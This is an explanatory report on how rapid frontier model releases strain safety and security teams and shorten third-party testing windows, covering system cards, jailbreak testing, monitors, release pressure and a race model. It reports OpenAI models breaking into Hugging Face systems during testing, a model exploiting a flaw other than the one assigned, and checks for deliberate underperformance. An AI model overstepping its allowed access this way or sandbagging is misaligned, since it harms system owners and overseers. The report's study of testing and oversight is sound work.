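# Fast model releases and the workload of safety and security teams at large AI developers

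## What safety and security teams do before and after a model is released

Large AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose models and sell access to them. Before the public can use a new model, a safety team and a security team work on it. The safety team tests what the model can and will do, and builds limits on harmful use or behaviour. The security team protects the company's systems, its users' data and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and handles reports of flaws in any of these.

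New models now come out every few weeks, and some employees, outside testers and security researchers argue that safety and security teams cannot keep up. This concern became prominent after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in July 2026. Axios covered the breach in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

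GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example of the process, though not a typical one. OpenAI judged it the first of its models to reach a "Critical" level of hacking skill, took extra precautions, and documented them at length.

### From training to launch

OpenAI's staff use a new model before customers do, mostly to write code, and a model that is good at hacking can do harm there too, so the preparations start inside the company. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document OpenAI published with the model to report its tests and known risks, describes these preparations. OpenAI's security measures included encrypting the saved copies of Astra, tightening access to them and isolating the networks where its riskier research ran. For safety, staff gave Astra a set of behaviour tests that it had to pass before employees could use it, and switched on monitoring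 that pages a person who can stop a task. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet these rules.

Capability tests determine how dangerous the model could be, either in the wrong hands or on its own. OpenAI judges the results against its *Preparedness Framework*, which has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, the company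 announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached it.

The cyber tests show why this stage is hard to speed up. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled, which suggested that it had seen old vulnerabilities in training. Staff therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. In another trial, experts had Astra attack a browser without hints. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the real product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official version. This one trial on one target took 41 hours of running time, not counting the experts' own hours.

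Trials like these also create work. Astra found previously unknown flaws in other people's software, which OpenAI had to report to the maintainers.

Outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, also test models, usually with access granted by the developer. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hard hacking challenges, against 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested Astra's knowledge of biology. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined whether people could catch misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. The institute did not complete the tests in which Astra acts as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. It noted that its limited testing window, the time evaluators have with a model before its release, had reduced the depth of its analysis.

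Meanwhile, the safety team trains the model to refuse harmful requests, then tries to get past those refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. On one set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further layers of protection surround the model. One reads patterns inside the model while it is writing an answer and can hold the answer back for a check. These patterns differ from model to model, so staff have to train and tune this layer again for every release, however good the last version was.

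OpenAI tested the whole system for misuse, partly through an automated search for jailbreaks. It estimates that one measured part of that search used the equivalent of 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, and staff then had to add protections against them.

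Access controls come next, and they depend on both teams. OpenAI reserves Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for verified security professionals, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When asked to write a working demonstration of an exploit, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks without that access and 92% with it. A thief who takes over a trusted account therefore gets a model far more capable of hacking, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for. Even if the safety team does its part perfectly, the protection fails if the login system is weak. The security team also depends on the safety team, since it cannot decide how strong a test environment must be until somebody has measured how well the model breaks out of one.

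OpenAI bases its release decision on all this evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different departments, makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. Third-party evaluators supply evidence but do not make the decision.

Anthropic's releases follow a similar process. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests run before deployment under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's framework. The card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, includes a section on how the company decides to release a model.

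### After launch

Once customers have the model, much of the work is monitoring. For Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, and that can pause or end the conversation. The monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before it steps in. OpenAI's production monitoring also ranks the problems it detects and pages the security team for those of the highest rank. Other staff review accounts that look dangerous and can restrict or ban them. A rapid-response programme handles new jailbreaks around the clock. In a progress report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described how its platform safety teams monitor models in use and pass what they learn to the teams working on the next models.

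Documentation work also continues after release. OpenAI amended the Astra system card on 9, 22 and 29 September. On 22 September it corrected a set of health-test scores that a misconfiguration had distorted and added test results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two further models it was then releasing, so work on one release overlapped with work on the next.

Throughout this work, outsiders send in vulnerability reports, which describe flaws that could be exploited. Someone has to triage each report, which means finding out whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. Some companies pay for valid reports through a bug bounty.

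### Security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws

Security teams aren't responsible for every flaw in an AI product. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* from Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offers a workable way to decide which flaws are theirs. It sorts Transluce's findings into two categories.

Transluce defines a *security vulnerability* as a reproducible weakness that is widely considered undesirable, could soon lead to concrete harm by giving real help to malicious actors, and has a specific and feasible technical fix. Exposed chat logs are an example. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a bug in September 2026 that would give an attacker on a compromised device a ChatGPT user's entire private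 chat history.

A *behavioural flaw* is a problem in how the model acts or how its safeguards respond. Transluce's list includes flattery, manipulation, deception and failures around mental health. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a person in a mental-health crisis has a behavioural flaw, even if all the company's servers and passwords are secure.

Security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws need different fixes. An engineer can patch a vulnerability that leaks chat logs and check that the patch works. A model that gives bad advice may need new training, and the cause may be a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. For this reason, Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days, but decides case by case whether to give advance notice of a behavioural flaw.

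Jailbreaks don't fit neatly under either safety or security. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request, as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its policy on technical vulnerabilities and asks people to report them through separate channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about the jailbreaks they find. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, had already contrasted the established disclosure system in software security with the improvised handling of AI flaws. This matters when counting unanswered reports, because a jailbreak report can go unanswered for lack of a proper channel even when the staff who would have read it have time.

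### Work with a date and work without one

Safety and security teams must finish most of their pre-release work by launch. Much of their other work has no deadline, or has one only for the first reply.

| Duty | Team | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and misuse tests | Safety, with third-party evaluators | The launch |
| Refusal training and per-model safeguards | Safety | The launch |
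| Access tiers and account checks | Both | The launch |
| System card | Safety, with material from security | The launch; corrections follow |
| Monitoring alerts | Both | The alert itself, at any hour |
| New jailbreaks after release | Safety | Their discovery |
| Vulnerability reports from outside | Security | At OpenAI, a target of three business days to acknowledge them |
| Repairs to infrastructure | Security | Nothing, unless managers set a date |

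Where the same people do both kinds of work, repairs probably wait during the week of a launch. This is an inference from how the work is arranged, and it does not show that anyone at a particular company put off a repair. OpenAI employees did tell the Times anonymously that the company was reviewing what its new models did in testing while hackers kept sending warnings about open vulnerabilities.

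Managers can also set a deadline for work that has none by holding the launch until the work is finished. OpenAI did this with Astra when it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to harden the systems that training runs on, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Two days before the launch, OpenAI still declined to give a specific time frame, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

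### The claim as a chain

The argument that fast releases endanger the public has several steps, and people who make it tend to run them together. Laid out in order, it goes like this:

1. Developers leave less time between one major model and the next (a shorter release interval).
2. Evaluators get shorter testing windows.
3. Safety and security staff take on more work than they can finish.
4. Reports from outside go unanswered, and warnings from inside go unheeded.
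5. Someone comes to harm, through a break-in, a data leak or misuse of a model.

Each link can hold or fail separately, so evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

Safety tests can be short for reasons other than frequent releases. Some releases need less testing than others. For example, OpenAI did not run separate Critical-level biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, because Luna had scored below an older model. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they now get days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, said the testing windows are short because companies give access voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them.

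A company can avoid overloading its staff during a short window by adding people or automating some of the work. At OpenAI, AI systems now triage almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

A busy team can still answer reports. When the security firm Hacktron showed that it could take over the accounts of several OpenAI employees, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report, according to Hacktron's account in The Hacker News (2026).

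Employees' warnings may go straight to executives. Two OpenAI employees told the Times that they had warned executives about poor monitoring of models during testing, and that the executives replied that the tests had to be done as fast as possible to keep the release on time. If their account is right, the executives understood the warning and prioritized the release date. Release pressure (the push from competitors, investors or managers to ship a model by a given date) would then have directly influenced the decision, and a larger staff might not have changed it. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes any security report or concern seriously.

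Whether a neglected flaw leads to actual harm depends on who finds it first. Hacktron's researchers reached an internal code repository, proved their access by proposing a harmless change, and stopped there.

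## How often new models are released, and what sets the date

The table below shows the intervals between major model releases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from August 2025 to November 2026. It includes the general-purpose models that each company offers for the hardest tasks, which at Anthropic means both the Opus and the Fable lines. It leaves out specialised coding models and Google's smaller Flash models. The last column lists some of the other models each company released before its next major one.

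| Developer | Major model | Release date | Days since its previous major model | Other models before the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | |
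| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September), GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Between February and June 2026 | about 41 on average | |
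| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | about 41 on average | Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 45 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 39 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 48 | |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | – | |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 | |
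| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 223 | |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 41 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen (12 November), Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

Most of the recent dates come from the developers. OpenAI's dated list of releases covers GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 Terra, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the date for GPT-6.2. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) give Google's dates for those two models. The date for Hydrogen comes from a blog's round-up, *November 2026 AI Models* (TecAdmin, 2026). Sources differ by a day on Argon, which *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (Free Press Journal) dates to 1 October.

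OpenAI's intervals range from 29 to 97 days and have not steadily shortened. The latest, 75 days, is also the median. Anthropic's were mostly shorter in the second half of 2026, at 45, 39, 21 and 48 days. Anthropic had released models at roughly that rate since February. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all came out within 124 days of Opus 4.6, on average about 41 days apart. Google took more than seven months to go from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Argon, then released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks.

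Releases look much more frequent when the count includes smaller models. OpenAI launched models on five dates between 3 September and 17 November, on average 19 days apart. From 1 September to 18 November, the three companies together launched models on at least 11 days, or about one a week. This combined rate matters most to third-party evaluators, because one organisation may test models for several developers.

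The claim that new models arrive every few weeks is true when counting all models. For major models alone, it is more accurate for Anthropic since February than for OpenAI.

### Limits of the count

A smaller model usually creates less new work than a major one. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* reports that OpenAI trained the two models with methods similar to Astra's. Staff could therefore probably reuse some of what they had built and learned for Astra, but some protections have to be retrained for every model.

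Version numbers are a poor guide to how much is new. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as a "new frontier model", though its number suggests a minor update. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The safety team can test the shared model's abilities once, but it has to check two sets of safeguards, and somebody has to vet the applicants. Google names its Gemini 4 models after chemical elements, and the newest, Neon, is a tier below Carbon.

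The apparent pace also depends on which date counts as the release. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June and released it widely on 9 July. With the wide release date, the gap between releases falls from 77 days before GPT-5.6 to 56 days after it, which looks like a sharp acceleration. With the preview date, the gap rises from 64 days to 69, which looks like a slight slowdown.

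The time between releases doesn't show how long a model was tested, because a developer can work on several models in parallel. Opus 5.5 came out 21 days after Fable 5.1, but Anthropic may have tested it for longer than that. Short intervals make it more likely that work on one model overlaps with work on the next.

### What pushes the date forward

A model that is ready to take the lead today may be second-best if its developer holds it back for two months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, lasted a median of about seven weeks.

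Launches can follow each other closely. In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released Carbon on the 10th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. All three companies may have planned their launches months earlier, so the dates alone can't establish TecAdmin's claim that OpenAI had "answered" its rivals. The prices are a better hint that the companies watch each other. Anthropic cut the price of Fable from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices.

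OpenAI was also still changing GPT-6.2 shortly before launch. Early testers complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped tasks too soon and gave confusing answers. OpenAI said some of them had missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Such late changes are what one would expect if managers fix a date and engineers keep working until it arrives, though OpenAI did not say how it chose the date.

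The need for revenue adds to the pressure to release new models. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by 31 October, $10 billion more than a month before, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The same report mentions doubts about whether the company can keep growing this quickly as competition intensifies. Anthropic has also committed to spending more than $70 billion on computing power over the next 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. It has to pay those bills even if its next model is late. During a delay, customers keep paying for older models, but the company loses the growth that a better model would have brought, plus any customers who move to a rival.

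A planned share listing could have the same effect, since a company wants to look strong when it asks investors for money. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 one day before it began its roadshow, the series of meetings at which a company presents itself to investors. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists the two events consecutively. Anthropic (2026) announced that it then sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in an offering that closed on 20 November. No public statement links the model's release date to the roadshow, and a single coincidence is weak evidence of a connection.

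By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had put off its own listing to deal with safety concerns, Business Today reported. Earlier, in the summer, OpenAI was reportedly considering a delay to 2027 and hoping for a valuation above $1 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, so it may have had both safety and financial motives. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes that team's reorganisation as part of a streamlining before the listing. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team.

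### What pushes the date back

Governments can stop or reverse a release. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using it or Mythos, its less restricted counterpart. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable search for security flaws. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. The company worked with the government on a system to detect and block such jailbreak attempts, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the ban.

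OpenAI faced the same concern before it launched GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first limited the model to trusted partners, so the wide release came 13 days after the preview. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default. The Center for AI Safety reported that both companies asked for a more predictable procedure.

These restrictions gave the companies more time before a wide release but did not necessarily reduce their staff's workload. Anthropic's employees had to build and test a new safeguard while the company's other work continued. On 30 June, the same day it announced that the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic also launched Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026).

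Developers also delay models on their own initiative. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. This helps explain why 75 days passed between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI still released two smaller models in the GPT-6.1 family.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next generation of models. Reports disagree about which stage he meant. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* says the company moved the start of pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. Omni's *Anthropic senarelägger släpp*, a Swedish report, describes a six-week wait before the public release. Starting training later gives the security team more time to protect the model's weights, but it gives evaluators more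 time to test only if the release date moves by more than the start of training.

Amodei said that the delay was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it. He also argued that six weeks is significant in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Epoch's figure, six weeks is most of a typical lead. Anthropic's shares were nevertheless up 8% at $99, HuffPost Greece reported, citing the Financial Times. Share prices move for many reasons, but in this case, at least, a newly listed company announced a delay without obvious harm to its share price.

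### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out when competitors would give up caution for speed. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only one can win. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
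- *μ* sets how much capability matters compared with caution. When it is large, skill usually decides the race. When it is small, a weak team can win by cutting corners.
- *s* is the caution that a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI turns out to be safe.
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team does not mind if a rival wins. At 1, a rival's victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

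The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so any caution slows a team down. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of the others. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, with full enmity (*e* = 1). Team A has a capability of 0.8 and Team B has 0.5. If A chose a caution of 0.4, its score would be 0.4, and B could win by lowering its own caution to just under 0.1. B would accept the resulting risk of disaster, above 90%, because losing to A is worth nothing to it. A therefore has to lower its caution to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.5, and B cannot beat that even with no caution at all. A, the more capable team, wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

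When capabilities are public, the leader's caution equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example were 0.5, A could raise its caution to 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40%. B would no longer gain by cutting its own caution to overtake A, because a safe AI built by A would now be worth something to B.

If Team C joins with a capability of 0.7 and enmity is full again, A's lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. A new competitor will not always be this close to the leader, but the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one will be. With *μ* at 1, full enmity and public capabilities, the average risk for *n* teams is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 67% for two teams, 75% for three and 83% for five.

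In the model, an extra team can make the outcome slightly safer when each team knows only its own capability and enmity between teams is low. The best team in a larger group is likely to be more capable, and with little enmity it can use that advantage to be more cautious. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

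Parts of this describe today's developers well. A handful of companies with similar capabilities compete, and each can see from public benchmarks roughly where the others stand. The leader is only slightly ahead, and the model predicts little caution when the lead is that small. Amodei's remark about six weeks expresses the same reasoning from inside a company.

The idea of a single race with one winner fits current releases much less well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their models side by side, and a company that loses the lead in September can regain it in November. Losing one round hurts a company far less than the race model assumes, which should leave more room for caution. The companies may see current releases as steps towards one decisive system, in which case the race model would fit better.

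Harm is also spread unevenly in practice. In the model, a disaster hurts every team equally, whereas a leak of private chats hurts the users first and then the company. The model leaves out the company's reputation, which gives it a reason to be careful. The company also has a reason to be careless, because other people bear much of the damage.

In the model, more caution always means less speed. Fable 5 is a counterexample, because Anthropic had to build a better safeguard before it could sell Fable 5 again. The model also leaves out governments that can block a release and the option of hiring more people so that careful testing takes less time. Its percentages are therefore not estimates of real danger, but the model is useful for explaining why a leader with a close rival thinks it has less room for caution.

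### How staff and executives describe the pressure

AI industry employees raised the pace of development as an issue in a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter is evidence of what its signatories believe about their industry, but not of how many days of testing a particular model lost.

Amodei used nearly the same words for the title of his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators on its own, but coordinating pace requires rivals to take part. Without them, a team that becomes more careful may lose, which is the problem Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe. Amodei knows the pressure at first hand, but he is not neutral, since Anthropic would benefit if its competitors slowed down too.

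The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops large models, wrote that "Dario is right". These competing executives accept this description of the race, but agreeing with an essay requires little of them. None of the three companies in the table stopped releasing models afterwards.

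Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, disagreed. He suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If he is right, a company can resist release pressure without an industry agreement. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic give his view some support, but a company that is willing to wait a few weeks may still be unwilling to wait as long as its safety team would like.

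President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown for a different reason. Axios reported in September that he considered a strong and smart president the only guardrail that AI needs, and later that month he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His administration had blocked Fable 5 three months earlier, so the US government has been willing to hold back a particular model over a particular danger even though the president opposes slowing the whole industry.

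Altman agreed in September that the frontier needed pacing, and he gave safety concerns as the reason for delaying OpenAI's listing. But he also said on 1 December, at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, that progress had accelerated sharply in 2026 and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

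## How much time is left for testing before release

The second step in the argument is that faster releases leave evaluators less time with each model. The usual evidence is four press figures: six months for GPT-4 in 2023, one week for GPT-4o in 2024, days for o3 in 2025, and days instead of weeks for some testers in 2026. These figures are hard to compare as a trend because the six months covered a whole testing programme, the one week covered a single set of in-house tests, and the days are what individual testers said they got.

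### Reports from 2023 to 2025

The first three figures are history. They all concern OpenAI, and models that it has since replaced.

The six-month figure for GPT-4 comes from the Financial Times, which cited it in April 2025 to show how much testing time had shrunk. OpenAI's own account is roughly consistent with it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of publicly disclosed testing periods by the Substack writer miclchen, reports that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but did not state how long any of them had access to the model.

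In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o into one week. Its sources were three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. They said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush through a new testing protocol to meet the May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

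OpenAI used that week to run the tests under its Preparedness Framework, which it was applying to a major new model for the first time. A member of the testing team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the team had only one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said it was enough to complete the tests. His team had held dry runs in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held also said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

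The same team member had agreed a fallback plan with executives in April. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, and it meant a bad result would change which version OpenAI released but not necessarily the release date.

The one-week figure applies only to the Preparedness tests, and other testing of GPT-4o lasted much longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had access to successive versions from early March to late June 2024. About ten weeks of that period came before the launch on 13 May.

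A Financial Times report of April 2025 on OpenAI's safety testing cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, and that the tests had become less thorough. One current tester called this "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

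Some complaints were about the quality of the tests. Developers can find out how dangerous a model could become by fine-tuning it, or training it further on specialised material such as biology data. OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, instead of the version it released.

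OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that the company followed best practices and documented them openly.

At least one outside group, METR, had more than a few days. miclchen notes that METR tested o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, for 15 days according to OpenAI and "only three weeks" according to METR. The people who spoke to the Financial Times could still be right, since a developer can give some groups weeks and others only days.

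### What testers said in July 2026

The most recent complaint, that some testers now get days instead of weeks, is also the least specific. Axios did not say how many testers made the complaint, which developers they meant or which models they had tested, and it printed no developer's reply. The report is good evidence that testers were unhappy in mid-2026 with how much time they got, but it can't show how much that time had shrunk.

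### Access periods that evaluators have stated

Published records for individual models are more exact. The table below gives the testing periods stated for models released in 2025 and 2026. Besides METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers include SecureBio, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other misaligned behaviour.

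| Model | Released | Evaluator | Stated period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in a single week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
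| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | First access 12 days before launch; length of testing not stated |
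| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Most of these figures come from miclchen, who used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and then checked and corrected some of the entries. The figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max match the original documents from Anthropic and METR. The list leaves out evaluations of undisclosed length, so its figures may not be typical.

The testing times in the table fluctuate rather than steadily decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models rose from less than a week to eight days, then fell to three. Very short testing windows also predate the current pace of releases. In September 2024, METR had only six days with o1-preview before its tests ended.

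A longer gap between releases does not always give evaluators more time. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, the longest gap between Anthropic's major models from November 2025 to November 2026, yet the UK institute had three working days with it, the shortest period in the table. Anthropic may have needed most of those 73 days to train the model.

The stated periods stop in April 2026, so they cannot confirm or refute what testers told Axios in July. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) described the kinds of access it had received but not how long it had that access. The UK institute said that a limited testing window had reduced the depth of its work on GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with the testers' complaints.

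The EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Of the testing windows in the table, only METR's access to GPT-5, which began four weeks before the release, could have reached that length.

An evaluator can continue testing a model after its release, as METR has done. It published its evaluation of GPT-4o on 7 August 2024, almost three months after the release, and its evaluation of Claude 3.7 in April 2025, according to the list in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Late results can still help improve the tests for the next model, but they can't affect the decision to release the model already released.

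### How a two-week window shrinks

The stated length of a window can be misleading, because evaluators can't always use all of it. METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model:

- **4 November 2025:** METR received an early checkpoint.
- **7 November:** It received a second checkpoint.
- **11 November:** OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final.
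- **12 November:** OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally run its tests again.
- **14 November:** METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report to review.
- **19 November:** METR published its report.

Apart from some work on the early checkpoint, all the results in the published report date from after the bug notice. METR had two days between that notice and its first draft, and at most a week between the notice and publication. Before the notice, METR's staff had read many failed runs by the early checkpoint and found seven faulty or unclear tasks, so the model had sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to its ability.

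OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, while testing of its next model was under way. It told METR about the bug the same day.

METR also left some checks incomplete. It checked only 81 transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and hoped to cover all its main runs in future. It could not precisely compare its own scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task) with OpenAI's. METR attributed this to its infrastructure and did not say that more time would have helped.

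### How long a test takes to run

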